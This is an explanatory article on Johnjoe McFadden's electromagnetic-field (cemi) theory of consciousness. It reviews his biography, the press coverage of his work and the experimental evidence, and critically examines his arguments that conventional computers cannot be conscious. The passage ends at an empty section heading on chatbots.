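# Johnjoe McFadden's public writing and commentary on consciousness and AI

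## Who McFadden is and where he has addressed the public

Johnjoe McFadden is a professor of molecular genetics at the University of Surrey in England. He has also proposed a theory that conscious experience is the electromagnetic field the brain produces. He calls it conscious electromagnetic information (cemi) field theory and has been explaining it to general readers since 2000. He concludes from the theory that conventional computers will never be conscious, however fast they get, but that computers that work through electromagnetic fields could be.

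McFadden comes from Donegal in Ireland and grew up in the UK, according to the speaker biography for his public Royal Institution lecture, *How Occam's Razor Changed the World of Science*. He trained as a biochemist. His University of Surrey staff profile, *Professor Johnjoe McFadden*, lists a doctorate from Imperial College in 1982, six years of research at London hospitals and a lectureship at Surrey from 1988. His laboratory work is on the genetics of microbes, including the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, rather than on the brain.

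His other speciality is quantum biology, which asks whether quantum effects play a role in how living cells work. McFadden reported in *Latest Blog Posts* that the Leverhulme Trust gave Surrey £1 million in 2018 for a doctoral training centre in the subject under him and the physicist Jim Al-Khalili. He and Al-Khalili wrote a popular book, *Life on the Edge* (2014). McFadden's *Life Is Simple* (2021) is a history of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest adequate explanation. His theory of consciousness goes back to an earlier book, *Quantum Evolution* (2000).

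McFadden, a geneticist, told Norm Nason in *Johnjoe McFadden* (2007) how he came to work on consciousness. He had come across work suggesting that quantum mechanics might explain a puzzle in bacterial genetics, and decided to write a book about quantum mechanics and biology. He planned a chapter on the theory of Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, who trace consciousness to quantum processes in the brain. When he read about their theory he found it "utterly unconvincing", but he became persuaded that consciousness needed some sort of field, and the brain already had an electromagnetic one. Despite what the book's title suggests, his cemi field theory relies on this ordinary kind of field, which also carries radio, and not on exotic quantum states.

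### The ideas a reader needs

Consciousness here means subjective experience. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is for a person tasting coffee and presumably is not for a thermostat. Consciousness is distinct from intelligence, since a machine might solve hard problems and feel nothing. The distinction matters here because McFadden often speaks of awareness and general intelligence together.

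The brain has around 100 billion neurons, and each keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons push that voltage up or down. Once the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires. Pores in the membrane called ion channels open, charged atoms rush through, and a pulse runs down the neuron's fibre. At the far end, the pulse makes the neuron release chemicals, which cross a narrow gap, the synapse, and act on the next neuron.

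Electric charges and currents also produce an electromagnetic (EM) field, which spreads through the surrounding space and pushes on other charges. Every firing neuron therefore slightly disturbs the field in nearby tissue. McFadden (2020), in *Integrating information in the brain’s EM field*, put the reach of a single neuron's disturbance at about 80 micrometres, a range that includes at most about 200 other neurons. These disturbances add up when many neurons fire in step and largely cancel when they fire out of step. An electroencephalogram (EEG) picks up the combined result through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers agree that the field exists but disagree about whether it does anything and whether it has anything to do with experience.

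McFadden invokes a field because of the binding problem, which he explained to Nason using the example of a tree. When somebody looks at a tree, different neurons in widely separated parts of the brain process its colour, movement and texture. This information doesn't come together in any one place, yet the person sees one whole tree with its leaves and swaying branches.

Cemi field theory holds that consciousness is information in the brain's electromagnetic field, where the contributions of scattered neurons merge. It also holds that the field helps determine which neurons fire, and that people experience this influence as free will.

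### From the first book to the first question about AI

*Quantum Evolution* used a shorter name for the theory, the conscious electromagnetic field theory, or cem. McFadden developed it in two papers for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2002. By January 2005 his web page at Surrey had a short account for the public, which a philosophy blogger found. The blog post, in Conscious Entities' *Archive for January, 2005* (2005), credited him with avoiding epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness is a by-product with no effects of its own.

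A longer version is on his present website. McFadden, in *The Conscious Electromagnetic Information (cemi) Field Theory*, gives no date, but he cites his own work up to 2023 there. AI comes in almost at once. Against the idea that consciousness simply appears when computation grows complex enough, he points to the internet, with its millions of linked computers, and asks whether anyone seriously expects it to turn on its makers like HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Further down he lists thirteen predictions of the theory, and two of them concern machines: conventional computers will never be conscious, and computers that compute through EM field interactions will be. He puts both among the predictions that nobody has yet tested. (The bookkeeping is a little loose. He claims abundant evidence for numbers 1 to 8 and then lists 8 to 13 as untested.)

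The same page answers common questions, which give some idea of his audience. McFadden says the theory cannot account for telepathy because the field outside the head is far too weak. He also rules out ghosts, since a field needs a source and anyone could trace it. He is more open to survival after death, suggesting that if physics conserves information, awareness might survive in some form.

Most of McFadden's writing for newspapers and magazines has been about subjects other than consciousness and AI. His publisher's biography, Hachette UK's *JohnJoe McFadden*, lists *The Guardian*, *The Washington Post* and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* as papers he has written for, and Nason gave his *Guardian* subjects as quantum mechanics, evolution and genetically modified crops. In one *Guardian* article, "The Unselfish Gene" (6 May 2005), as summarised in The Wilson Quarterly's *Genework*, he argued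 that the hunt for single genes "for" schizophrenia or criminality had mostly failed, and that biologists were turning to systems biology, the study of whole networks of interacting parts.

McFadden discussed AI in his interview with Nason, first published on 26 November 2007 on the website Machines Like Us. Nason recalls in *Interviews* that he ran the popular science site from 2006 to 2016 and devoted it mainly to cognitive science and AI. Asked what his theory meant for artificial intelligence, McFadden predicted that computers that compute "only through wires" would never acquire general intelligence or awareness, whereas machines whose parts interacted through fields would have both. He made this prediction fifteen years before ChatGPT was released. He added that several of his grant proposals for work on field-sensitive computers had failed to convince European funding bodies, and he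 invited potential sponsors to contact him.

McFadden and Nason also discussed synthetic life. A team at Vanderbilt University had drawn up a blueprint for an artificial cell with only 115 genes, and McFadden had told Nason that he would eat his shorts if they managed to build it. He reasoned that mycoplasmas, the simplest bacteria that reproduce themselves, have about 500 genes, and that natural selection would have reduced that number if life could survive with fewer. He still thought that people could in principle build a living cell from scratch, though probably not in his lifetime. Similarly, he thinks artificial minds are possible in principle but that the current blueprint leaves out something essential.

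For the next dozen years his popular work was largely about quantum biology. McFadden's *A Quantum Leap*, published in the magazine *The Biologist* in 2013, is about quantum effects in living things. So is McFadden and Al-Khalili's *Science AMA Series* (2015), a public question session on Reddit about *Life on the Edge*. McFadden's 2014 blog posts deal with Golden Rice, eugenics and Ebola. The Royal Institution lecture and a magazine essay, McFadden's *A Simple Way to Navigate Life’s Complexity*, are related to the book on Occam's razor.

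### The press release of October 2020

McFadden's paper on integrating information came out in the journal *Neuroscience of Consciousness* on 22 September 2020. Four weeks later, the University of Surrey announced it in a press release, *New theory of consciousness proposed by Surrey Scientist* (2020), which ends with a statement from McFadden. He said that philosophers, theologians and mystics have pondered for millennia how brain matter becomes aware, and added, "I believe this mystery has now been solved". The press office wrote that the theory "could pave the way towards the development of conscious AI", and that with the right technical development, robots that are aware and think for themselves could become a reality.

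In the paper, McFadden dated the theory to his 2000 book and traced it through articles of 2002 and 2013, although the press office used the word "new" in its headline and twice more below it. He also cited other scientists who had proposed similar theories at around the same time, none of whom the press office mentioned. In 2020 he extended the theory with the idea that the brain's field computes across space at a single moment instead of through a series of steps.

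Near the end of the paper, McFadden conceded "many unanswered questions", including important ones such as how much synchrony conscious thought requires, how drugs and anaesthetics affect the field, and whether the field has any causal role in the brains of animals. Anaesthetics abolish consciousness, so if consciousness is the field, their effect on the field is one of the first things one would want to know. He also listed untested predictions, such as that suitably shaped radio or microwave fields should strengthen or block a particular movement.

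The paper and the press office's account of it differ even more on conscious machines. The press office introduced the robots. In the paper, McFadden relies on one experiment at the University of Sussex, in which researchers evolved an electronic circuit by trial and selection and ended up with one that seemed to compute partly through its EM field. As far as he knew, nobody had taken the approach further. He wrote that, if the theory is correct, it offers "a possible route" to an artificial conscious mind.

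The press office removed the paper's conditions, but much of the release's confidence came from McFadden himself. In the paper, he claimed that moving from the brain's matter to its energy "effortlessly solves the binding problem", and he called the EM field the only feasible physical basis for integrated conscious information. The release's line about today's computers not showing the slightest spark of consciousness comes almost word for word from the paper. McFadden also used the word "solved" in a statement under his own name.

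Neuroscience News reprinted the university's press release nearly verbatim, including the word "solved", under the title *Researcher Proposes New Theory of Consciousness*. It used the sentence about thinking robots both in the text and as a picture caption. It also named the university as its source, linked to the paper and printed the abstract, so a careful reader could have found the mention of untested predictions. The article quoted no outside scientist, but one reader objected in the comments that the proposal had not solved the "hard problem" of why brain waves should give rise to experience at all.

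Annie Lennon rewrote the story for the site Labroots the next day. Lennon (2020), in *New Theory Says Consciousness Arises from Electromagnetic Energy*, kept the "solved" quotation in her second paragraph and likewise quoted nobody else. She left out the robots and wrote only that the theory may help to develop conscious AI. McFadden claims that computers and neurons integrate information *temporally*, through steps in time, but Lennon wrote "temporarily". McFadden made the same slip once in the paper, so the fault may not be hers. A more serious error is that Lennon explained the absence of conscious AI by our limited understanding and application of neural networks. On McFadden's theory, a better understanding of neural networks would not help as long as they ran on conventional chips, because the obstacle is the hardware.

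McFadden announced the paper himself on 25 October in a blog post headed "new paper published on cemi field theory of consciousness", which opened with the citation and the abstract.

### Essays and interviews since 2020

In April 2021 the online magazine *Aeon* published McFadden's essay "Brain wifi", in which he outlines the theory for general readers and argues that consciousness resides in the brain's field rather than its wiring. The subscription service Curio released a 22-minute audio edition on 22 April. Curio ends its summary of the essay by suggesting that the brain's field could offer clues to a new form of computing, and so to conscious machines.

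McFadden's 79-minute interview with Tevin Naidu, host of the podcast *Mind-Body Solution*, dates from 1 June 2024. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Mind-Body Solution* lists a segment on conscious AI that begins at 53:50 and lasts just under six minutes. It also lists segments on free will, telepathy and what happens to the field after death.

Another podcast interview, *On quantum biology* (2024), came out a week later, on 8 June. In it, McFadden and the host, Gaute Einevoll, discuss photosynthesis, smell, navigation and, more briefly, thinking. Einevoll recorded the conversation in late 2019, according to Chartable's episode notes, so it isn't evidence of what McFadden thinks of the AI systems that have appeared since.

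McFadden's most direct treatment of AI is a journal paper, *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, published in *Frontiers in Systems Neuroscience* on 25 June 2025. It starts from the proposal that the human brain is part digital computer and part field computer.

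## How he argues that consciousness is the brain's electromagnetic field

In the central scene of his *Aeon* essay, which Whereof One Can Speak's *Does Consciousness Reside in the Brain’s Electromagnetic Field?* reproduces at length, McFadden is watching his son's EEG in a hospital when a door slams in the hall. He wonders what it would be like to be one of the neurons responding to the noise and concludes that it wouldn't be like anything. He then asks the same about the electromagnetic field that produces the wiggly lines on the screen, and guesses that being the field would feel a lot like being his son.

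McFadden spends the rest of the essay arguing for that guess, mostly through images. The images are good, but a reader can easily overestimate how much of the physics they settle.

### What one neuron knows about a door

McFadden treats a neuron as a binary digit because it either fires or doesn't. That single bit may correlate with a door slamming, but it carries no information about the door's shape or colour. By "knowing" he means only that the states of two things vary together, so that one carries information about the other.

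He is right that no single neuron describes the door. But one bit is too low a figure, because McFadden himself says that a neuron's information is its firing rate, and a rate comes in degrees. If a neuron's rate had eight distinguishable levels, it would carry three bits, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Three bits wouldn't describe a door either, so the correction doesn't undermine his argument.

Most neuroscientists would reply that billions of neurons know the door together. McFadden answers with the binding problem, which he discussed more fully in a journal article, his second paper of 2002. There he imagined replacing the neurons that process a picture of an "impossible" triangle with people who signal to each other by shaking hands. The network could give the right answer even though nobody in it had seen a triangle. He found it preposterous that a network of neurons should be aware of more than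 a network of people.

But the field fails the same test. At any instant, the electric field at one point in the brain has one strength and one direction, so no point in the field contains a door. If the field as a whole contains it, a defender of neurons can say the same of the network as a whole. McFadden's reason for counting the field as one thing and the network as many is that physics treats a field as a single continuous entity. But he acknowledged in his 2020 paper that the universe has only one electromagnetic field. Since that field extends beyond any one brain, something other than its continuity has to separate one person's mind from another's.

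### Wifi and the reach of the field

McFadden's best-known analogy is household wifi. One person streams a film, another a radio documentary and a third some music, and all of it is available at any point near the router. He argues that the brain's electromagnetic field likewise combines everything the neurons contribute into one whole that can be "downloaded" anywhere.

McFadden is right that overlapping fields add together at every point (superposition), but this doesn't bind signals into a single experience, as his theory requires. In the analogy, the film and the music share a field but remain separate programmes, and each phone has to pick out its own stream.

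The comparison with wifi also makes the field's reach seem far too long. A router sends out waves that travel away, while the field around neurons stays close to the charges that produce it and weakens quickly. Hunt and MacIver (2026) make this distinction in *A historical review of ephaptic field research*, although they support field theories of consciousness. McFadden also conceded in 2020 that signals in the brain's field act only locally unless chains of synchronised neurons pass them on.

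He made that concession while answering an objection about "split-brain" patients, who seem to have two separate consciousnesses after surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain. The objection is that cutting fibres should not divide consciousness if it is a single field. McFadden replied that the field is too weak to bridge the halves without synchronised neurons relaying the signal through those fibres. This is reasonable physics, but it means that nerve fibres join activity across long distances, which he had introduced the field to explain.

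A further problem is how much information the field can hold. On his website, McFadden writes that it contains "precisely the same information" as the circuitry that generates it. He had been more careful in his first journal paper on the theory, *Synchronous Firing and Its Influence on the Brain’s Electromagnetic Field* (McFadden, 2002). There he pointed out that nobody could work out the firing pattern from the field, because many patterns produce the same field, just as 7 + 3 and 6 + 4 produce the same total. He therefore predicted that two different firing patterns that generate the same net field should feel exactly alike. This is one of the few predictions that would distinguish his theory from neuronal theories, though he admitted that field-level effects would be hard to test.

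### Pebbles in a pond

To explain why synchronous firing matters, McFadden describes tossing a handful of pebbles into a pond, where the ripples cancel in some places and build bigger waves in others. He says that the fields of neurons firing out of step also cancel, giving "zero EM field", while neurons firing in step produce a field strong enough for him to see his desk.

If *N* neurons each contribute a wave of height 1 at the same frequency, the total height is *N* when the waves are in step. When their timing is random, each wave can be treated as an arrow of length 1 pointing in a random direction. With the arrows laid end to end, the total height is the distance from start to finish. The square of that distance is *N* plus a term for every pair of arrows. Those terms are positive as often as negative, so they average to zero, and the typical total height is the square root of *N*.

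| Neurons | Total if in step | Typical total if random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

A thousand is small next to a million, but it isn't zero. Real neurons differ in strength, position and orientation, which changes the numbers but doesn't make random waves cancel exactly. McFadden could drop "zero" and keep most of his point, since synchrony makes the field of a million neurons about a thousand times stronger, but the field would no longer seem like a switch that is either on or off. He needs a threshold, and in 2020 he proposed that the field has to be strong enough to change which neurons fire.

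He also argues that synchrony "makes no sense" if consciousness is in the neurons, because they would process the same information whether or not they fired together. But synchrony also affects ordinary neurons, since ten weak signals arriving together may push a neuron past its threshold when the same ten spread over a second would not. McFadden mentioned this mechanism, coincidence detection, in 2020 and answered that unconscious processing should need it just as much.

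The strongest synchrony often occurs without consciousness, as in epileptic seizures, and the slow waves of deep sleep are also highly synchronous. McFadden answered the point about seizures in 2002 by arguing that a field in which everything moves together carries very little information. That seems fair, but it means that a conscious field must be complex as well as strong and synchronised, and he has never said how complex it must be.

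### The experiments on synchrony

McFadden cites evidence from people and animals that awareness goes with neurons firing in synchrony. On his website he describes an experiment in Paris in which subjects looked at patterns that could be seen as faces. He writes that the neurons fired randomly when a subject saw only lines and "snapped into step" when the subject recognised a face. He concludes that awareness tracks the brain's electromagnetic field rather than neural firing alone.

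Studies like this in people generally use sensors outside the head, and McFadden called such evidence "indirect" in his first 2002 paper. Because those sensors register the combined field of a great many neurons, they can show that activity in distant regions has synchronized, but not that individual neurons kept firing at the same rate while only their timing changed, which his conclusion requires.

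The animal work, by Wolf Singer and colleagues, recorded from neurons directly. McFadden has described it in two ways that don't match. On the website, he writes that monkeys saw a stimulus at the edge of perception, and that their neurons fired at the same rate whether or not the monkeys noticed it, but fired in step only when they did. In the 2002 paper, he writes that monkeys watched two bars on a screen, and that neurons responding to the bars fired out of step when the bars moved in different directions and in step when they moved together. In that version, the picture changed along with the synchrony, so the result shows that synchrony reflects whether things move together. McFadden inferred what the monkeys were aware of.

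A second experiment from the same paper supports his argument better. Cats with a squint viewed competing images, and neurons responding to the image a cat attended to fired in synchrony, then fired randomly when the cat lost awareness of it. In 2020 McFadden added work from David Leopold's laboratory in Tübingen, where monkeys pulled a lever when a visual target disappeared. In V1 and V2, the first stages of visual processing in the cortex, neuron firing was unrelated to what the monkeys perceived, but slower changes in the local field were related to it, particularly at 9 to 30 cycles per second. The researchers also recorded from V4, further along the visual pathway, but McFadden reports the lack of a relation between firing and perception only for V1 and V2, so neurons elsewhere could still track perception.

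Even the best of these results can't separate the field's role from that of the neurons. Synchronised neurons always produce a stronger field, so anything that correlates with their synchrony will also correlate with the field's strength.

### Do weak fields change what neurons do?

The theory also requires the field to influence neurons in turn, or consciousness would have no effects. McFadden's case for this is much stronger than when he started. In the *Aeon* essay he cites David McCormick's work at Yale in 2010 and Christof Koch's at Caltech in 2011.

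McCormick and Flavio Fröhlich reported the Yale experiment in *Endogenous electric fields may guide neocortical network activity* (2010). They kept a slice of ferret visual cortex alive in artificial spinal fluid, where, according to Scientific American's *Cortical Call Out*, it behaved as though the ferret were in deep sleep. Then they surrounded it with an electric field about as strong as an intact brain's, which strengthened and synchronised the slice's slow rhythm. They also calculated a field from the slice's own activity in real time and applied it to the slice, which changed the activity again. Hunt and MacIver put the weakest effective field at 0.5 volts per metre. McCormick told Yale Alumni Magazine's *The wave* that such fields are "actively involved in guiding the activity of the brain". His claim is about activity, and presumably nobody thinks the slice had experiences.

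Koch's group used slices of rat cortex and up to twelve electrodes around single neurons. They blocked the synapses with drugs so that any effect had to come from the field. The field changed the voltage across a neuron's membrane by less than half a millivolt, too little to make a resting neuron fire. When the researchers injected current into 25 neurons to keep them firing, the field shifted the timing of the pulses towards a particular point in its cycle but didn't change their number.

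The field strength needed to influence firing depended on how fast the field oscillated. At one cycle per second, 0.74 volts per metre was enough. At 30 cycles per second it took 5.58, slightly more than the 5 volts per metre that the group gave as the usual upper limit in a living brain. This is awkward for McFadden, because the synchrony that Singer and others linked to perception occurs at 40 to 80 cycles per second. The field still slightly changed the voltage of non-firing neurons at those frequencies, but its effect on firing was weakest towards the higher frequencies.

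The numbers also weaken one of his older arguments. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses a coil on the scalp to induce electric fields in the brain, and it can disturb vision, speech and movement. McFadden argued in 2002 that since TMS fields are about as strong as the brain's own fields, the brain's own must also have effects. He assumed the brain's fields reach several tens of volts per metre and cited estimates of 20 to 150 for TMS. If the usual limit for the brain's fields is 5 volts per metre, TMS fields are four to thirty times stronger.

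Later work has mostly confirmed that fields influence neurons. Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues (2021), in *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex*, found that the tissue's own fields help synchronise neighbouring columns of cells. Hunt and MacIver give most weight to a 2019 experiment in which slow waves crossed a gap of up to 400 micrometres cut through brain tissue, where no synapse could carry them. They also revisit a 1951 experiment that put many neuroscientists off field theories. Karl Lashley's team placed gold foil and pins in the visual cortex of monkeys to short-circuit any field, and the monkeys saw as well as before. Hunt and MacIver reply that the fields permeate the whole tissue, so metal at the surface would not have disrupted them.

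The newest estimates of the field's effect on neurons are still small. *Effects of Extracellular Resistance on Neuronal Sensitivity*, a computer study from April 2026, is consistent with experiments in which fields of 1 to 2 volts per metre shifted membrane voltage without directly triggering a pulse. *The goo that binds us* (June 2026), which argues that resonating fields solve the binding problem, estimates that fields of 1 to 5 volts per metre shift the timing of a pulse by one to three milliseconds. Such figures depend on how well the models represent neurons and field together. In *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons*, Jæger and Tveito (2026) note that models usually treat the two separately and so neglect how they affect each other. They solved for both at once in two types of neuron.

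In some of the clearest cases of ephaptic coupling, fields seem to act on a specific target rather than broadcast widely. In the cerebellum, basket cells use their fields to inhibit Purkinje cells, and *Annihilation of action potentials induces electrical coupling between neurons*, published in April 2025, models how. A cap-like structure around the basket cell's ending, which seems to have evolved for this purpose, confines the current to its target. Elsewhere the coupling is diffuse, and Shifman and Lewis (2017), in *Neural Synchronization Through Electric Field Effects*, wrote that researchers generally assumed it to be negligible for that reason. That assumption now looks too strong, but evidence that fields shift the timing of neurons isn't evidence that fields are conscious.

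In 2002 McFadden himself distinguished a "weak interpretation", on which the field merely accompanies consciousness or is one of several things it needs, from a "strong" one, on which the field *is* consciousness. He preferred the strong one because it would solve so many puzzles. By 2020 he was calling the move from fields that influence neurons to fields that are conscious "a small step". It is the largest step in the theory, and no experiment on ephaptic coupling shows that fields are conscious.

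### Free will, and doing one thing at a time

McFadden takes free will to be the experience of the brain's electromagnetic field acting on neurons. His usual example is driving a familiar road while thinking about work. The driver steers without awareness until a sign warns of roadworks, and then the conscious mind takes over. On his account, the neurons that handle routine steering are either far from their firing threshold or well past it, so a weak field doesn't change whether they fire. A surprise leaves some neurons near that threshold, where the field can change whether they fire.

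"Free" is too strong a word for the will that McFadden's theory describes. He called the field's influence "entirely deterministic", because earlier neural activity produces every fluctuation in it. He defends the claim that conscious will has effects, which is a respectable position, but the Caltech results support only part of the mechanism. A field that shifts the timing of neurons already firing might change the outcome of a close decision, but nobody has shown this happening in a person making one.

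Another difficulty comes from Benjamin Libet's experiments, which found electrical activity building up in the brain as much as half a second before people became aware of intending to move. This suggests that awareness arrives too late to cause the movement. McFadden answered that the early field is too weak to affect neurons. In his account, the field grows as more neurons join in, and the person becomes aware of the intention only once the field is strong enough to influence firing. This is consistent with Libet's timing, but so are accounts that explain the same events by the growing network of neurons alone.

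In the essay, McFadden also tries to explain why people can do many things at once unconsciously but only one consciously. He gives the example of trying to divide 11,357 by 71 while concentrating on a game of chess. He says that unconscious tasks run along separate neural wires, whereas conscious ones share a single field and interfere like ripples. He proposes that this division evolved as skulls filled with neurons, whose fields began to disturb one another. In his account, natural selection insulated the circuits that the interference harmed and made the circuits that it helped more sensitive, which left a brain with an unconscious part and a conscious part.

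McFadden's wifi and pond analogies conflict. The wifi analogy, in which many messages share a field without interfering, is meant to explain the richness of experience, while the pond analogy, in which two thoughts sharing a field disrupt each other, is meant to explain its narrowness. Both effects are physically real, but McFadden gives no rule for when the brain's field behaves in each way. The narrowness also has a simpler possible explanation, since two tasks that need the same neurons would interfere with each other too.

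### Objections to a conscious field

McFadden calls his position a "scientific dualism", between matter and energy instead of matter and spirit. He illustrates it with E = mc², saying that he has only moved consciousness from the right side of the equation to the left. The equation relates mass to energy but has no bearing on which of them could be aware, and in 2020 he added that he wasn't proposing any conversion of one into the other. His contrast between neurons and fields is also less sharp than it sounds, because he argued in 2002 that the signal running along a nerve fibre is itself an electromagnetic disturbance. In that case the choice is between fields along the neuron and fields in the tissue around it, which are the same kind of physical process.

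One of the two voices in a 2005 dialogue on Conscious Entities objected that physical processes and experiences are so different that replacing one physical process with another brings us no closer to explaining experience, which is the hard problem again. McFadden replies with an idea from the philosopher David Chalmers, that information has a physical aspect and an experiential one. He says awareness is what complex information in a field feels like from the inside, and compares this to the way a field can appear electric to one observer and magnetic to another who is moving. This proposes where experience occurs but assumes that it would occur there. Physicists have equations that turn the electric description into the magnetic one, but McFadden has none that turn a description of a field into the experience of hearing a door slam.

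The same critic asked why only some fields should be conscious, given that the whole body and the Earth also generate them. McFadden counts as conscious only the part of the brain's field whose information reaches motor neurons, directly or through memory, and so can be reported. He needs a filter like this because he estimates that the brain's field carries about a trillion bits per second and conscious thought only about 40. The critic found the criterion arbitrary and asked how a field could be conscious at one moment because of effects it might have later.

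There is a deeper problem in how McFadden uses his words. In the second 2002 paper he separates "awareness", which is experience itself, from "consciousness", which is awareness that can communicate. Fields with no access to the motor system may then have awareness and be unable to show it. He even allowed that a single electron might have a very limited kind. So the criterion picks out the experiences that people can report, and leaves open which fields have experiences at all. By 2020 he was firmer. Only some matter is alive, he wrote, and likewise only fields with enough complexity and causal power are conscious, which rules out toasters. (Whether it rules out a wifi router is a question for his views on machines.)

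He has a better answer to the question of why phones, power lines and scanners don't disrupt thought. The fluids in the head screen out most outside electric fields. In the 2002 paper, McFadden cited a calculation that a power-line field of 1,000 volts per metre produces only 40 millionths of a volt per metre inside the head. Phone signals penetrate about a centimetre, but they oscillate far too fast to interact with brain waves. A scanner's steady magnetic field doesn't induce currents, whereas the changing fields of transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) do, and those currents affect thought. This explanation is sound physics, but it isn't evidence for a conscious field, because TMS would have the same effect if consciousness were entirely in the neurons.

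McFadden rules out telepathy and ghosts just as firmly, but his suggestion that awareness "might survive" death is hard to reconcile with his own theory. The suggestion depends on the conservation of information, which he notes nobody has proved. Even if information is conserved, neurons no longer sustain the field once they stop firing, and information scattered through the surroundings would no longer be integrated, which he says consciousness requires.

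## Why he says today's computers and chatbots are not conscious

In McFadden's theory, consciousness is a field that unites information and acts on neurons, so a machine without such a field feels nothing, however clever it is. In public he usually argues in the other direction, from the observation that computers aren't conscious to the theory.

### Sparks, HAL and the steam whistle

In the *Aeon* essay, McFadden writes that information processing "clearly isn't sufficient for conscious knowing". His evidence is that computers process a great deal of information and "have not exhibited the slightest spark of consciousness". The blogger at Whereof One Can Speak, who excerpted the essay, inserted "or so we believe" in brackets here.

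In the essay, McFadden takes it as a premise that computers are not conscious. His 2020 paper presents this as a fact that his theory explains. On his website, he lists as untested prediction number 11, that conventional computers "will never be conscious". The prediction goes further than the premise, which covers only computers so far. But anyone who could test the prediction could also test the premise, and he describes no test for either.

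On the same website, McFadden supports his comparison of the internet with HAL by adding that "nothing rendered in silicon remotely resembles a conscious mind". HAL is a poor test of consciousness because a machine could have goals that turn it against its makers without experiencing anything, and a conscious machine might be entirely docile. The internet is also a weak example. It mostly moves data between computers and doesn't run one joint computation, so someone who thinks computation produces consciousness needn't expect the internet to become conscious.

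McFadden also argues that consciousness must do something because it evolved, and that the obvious candidate for its function is letting us change our actions. The Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which accompanies the engine's work without influencing the machinery. McFadden links this view to people in AI who think consciousness simply comes with complex computation. He replies that bodies don't have steam whistles, and that if they did, the whistles would help the creatures that blew them to survive.

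Percy, Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues (2025) lend him some support in *The “Actor Framework” for artificial consciousness*. They set out what a theory of consciousness should explain before anyone uses it to design conscious machines, and they note that anyone who denies that consciousness has effects must explain why evolution seems to have refined it and how people come to talk about it. But evolution does keep some by-products, such as the sound of a heartbeat, which does nothing for circulation.

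The larger problem is that McFadden merges two views. Huxley denied that consciousness has effects, but computational functionalists, who think that running the right computation is enough for consciousness, usually don't, since computations plainly affect what a brain or a robot does. The steam-whistle argument therefore doesn't count against their view.

McFadden also has to avoid making the field in his own theory a by-product with no effect on the brain. In *The EM field theory of consciousness*, C C (2021) posted excerpts from the essay on a science forum, leaving out the passages on free will. The next day a reader concluded that the theory made consciousness a by-product of the brain's firing. The theory avoids that conclusion only if the field influences neurons, so McFadden has to require a similar influence in machines.

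### One gate, two ways of computing

McFadden explains what conventional machines lack with one of the simplest parts of a digital computer. An AND gate takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. In his 2020 account, the inputs arrive at one time, *t*₁, and the output appears slightly later, at *t*₂. The output depends on both inputs but can't contain them, because a 0 could have come from 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. By *t*₂ the inputs may already have changed. So no physical thing ever holds the combined information. He calls this an algorithm in time. (On his website he swaps this label with its opposite in one passage and gets them right a little further down.)

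He extends the point to a program that searches photographs for the actress Jennifer Aniston. By the time the last gate triggers the announcement that the program has found her, the first gates may be working on the next picture. He also borrows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a visitor to Oxford who sees the libraries and colleges and then asks where the university is. A university's offices process forms and grades and send out an offer letter, but the forms and grades never come together in one physical thing. McFadden thinks computers and networks of neurons integrate information only in this way.

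In an algorithm in space, by contrast, the inputs and output are present together in a field. In one of McFadden's examples, the inputs are two transmitters that oscillate for 1 and stay silent for 0. Their fields overlap, and a receiver signals only when both are oscillating. He says the receiver can be anywhere in the field, and he places the whole process at a single moment, *t*₁. His other example is iron filings around a magnet. A conventional computer could use Maxwell's equations for electromagnetic fields to work out step by step where the filings will settle, while the magnet's field "computes" the answer at once.

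Suppose the field gate's two transmitters are equally strong and in step, the receiver is the same distance from both, and each contributes a strength of 1 at the receiver.

| Input A | Input B | Output of the wired gate | Field strength at the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The field at the receiver has three possible values, while the wired gate's output has two, so the field keeps a little more information. But like the gate's output, it doesn't preserve both inputs, because it has the same value for A alone as for B alone. The field only adds the inputs, and the receiver completes the AND operation by responding to 2 but not to 1.

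The same receiver also wouldn't work in every position. McFadden says that the electric part of the field weakens with the square of distance. At half the distance from A, the receiver would pick up a strength of 4 from A alone and signal that both inputs were on even when B was silent. The single moment is also an idealisation, because a receiver needs time to distinguish an oscillating transmitter from a silent one. At 40 cycles per second, one cycle takes 25 milliseconds.

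Conventional computers keep more of their information present at the same time than McFadden suggests. Engineers hold a gate's inputs steady until its output has settled, so the inputs and output are present together for part of every cycle. A chatbot keeps the conversation in memory while it works out each new word, so its input is still there when the output appears. McFadden's contrast does hold for space, since information in a chip sits in separate places, whereas information in a field overlaps.

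Time also poses a problem for McFadden's theory. He takes his definition of binding from the psychologist Anne Treisman, who wrote of "our capacity to integrate information across time, space, attributes, and ideas". A melody takes several seconds to hear, and no momentary state of a field contains it. Something has to retain the earlier notes, most likely neurons. McFadden argues that photons, the particles of EM fields, including light, experience neither space nor time between emission and absorption, and that consciousness is what integrated information feels like from their point of view. But photons have no point of view in special relativity, because light moves at the same speed for every observer, so no observer can keep pace with it.

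He concludes from the two kinds of algorithm that no computer that "computes solely through matter" will ever be conscious, whatever its complexity, architecture or speed. In 2020 he expected a test of this "within a decade or so". He estimated that the brain performs a billion billion calculations per second, about 20 times his figure for the fastest supercomputer of 2019, and thought machines would soon catch up. By 2025 he was writing that computers rivalled the brain in power and speed and that nobody had yet made a conscious one. This supports his theory only if he has some way of knowing that the machines feel nothing.

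### What he has said about chatbots

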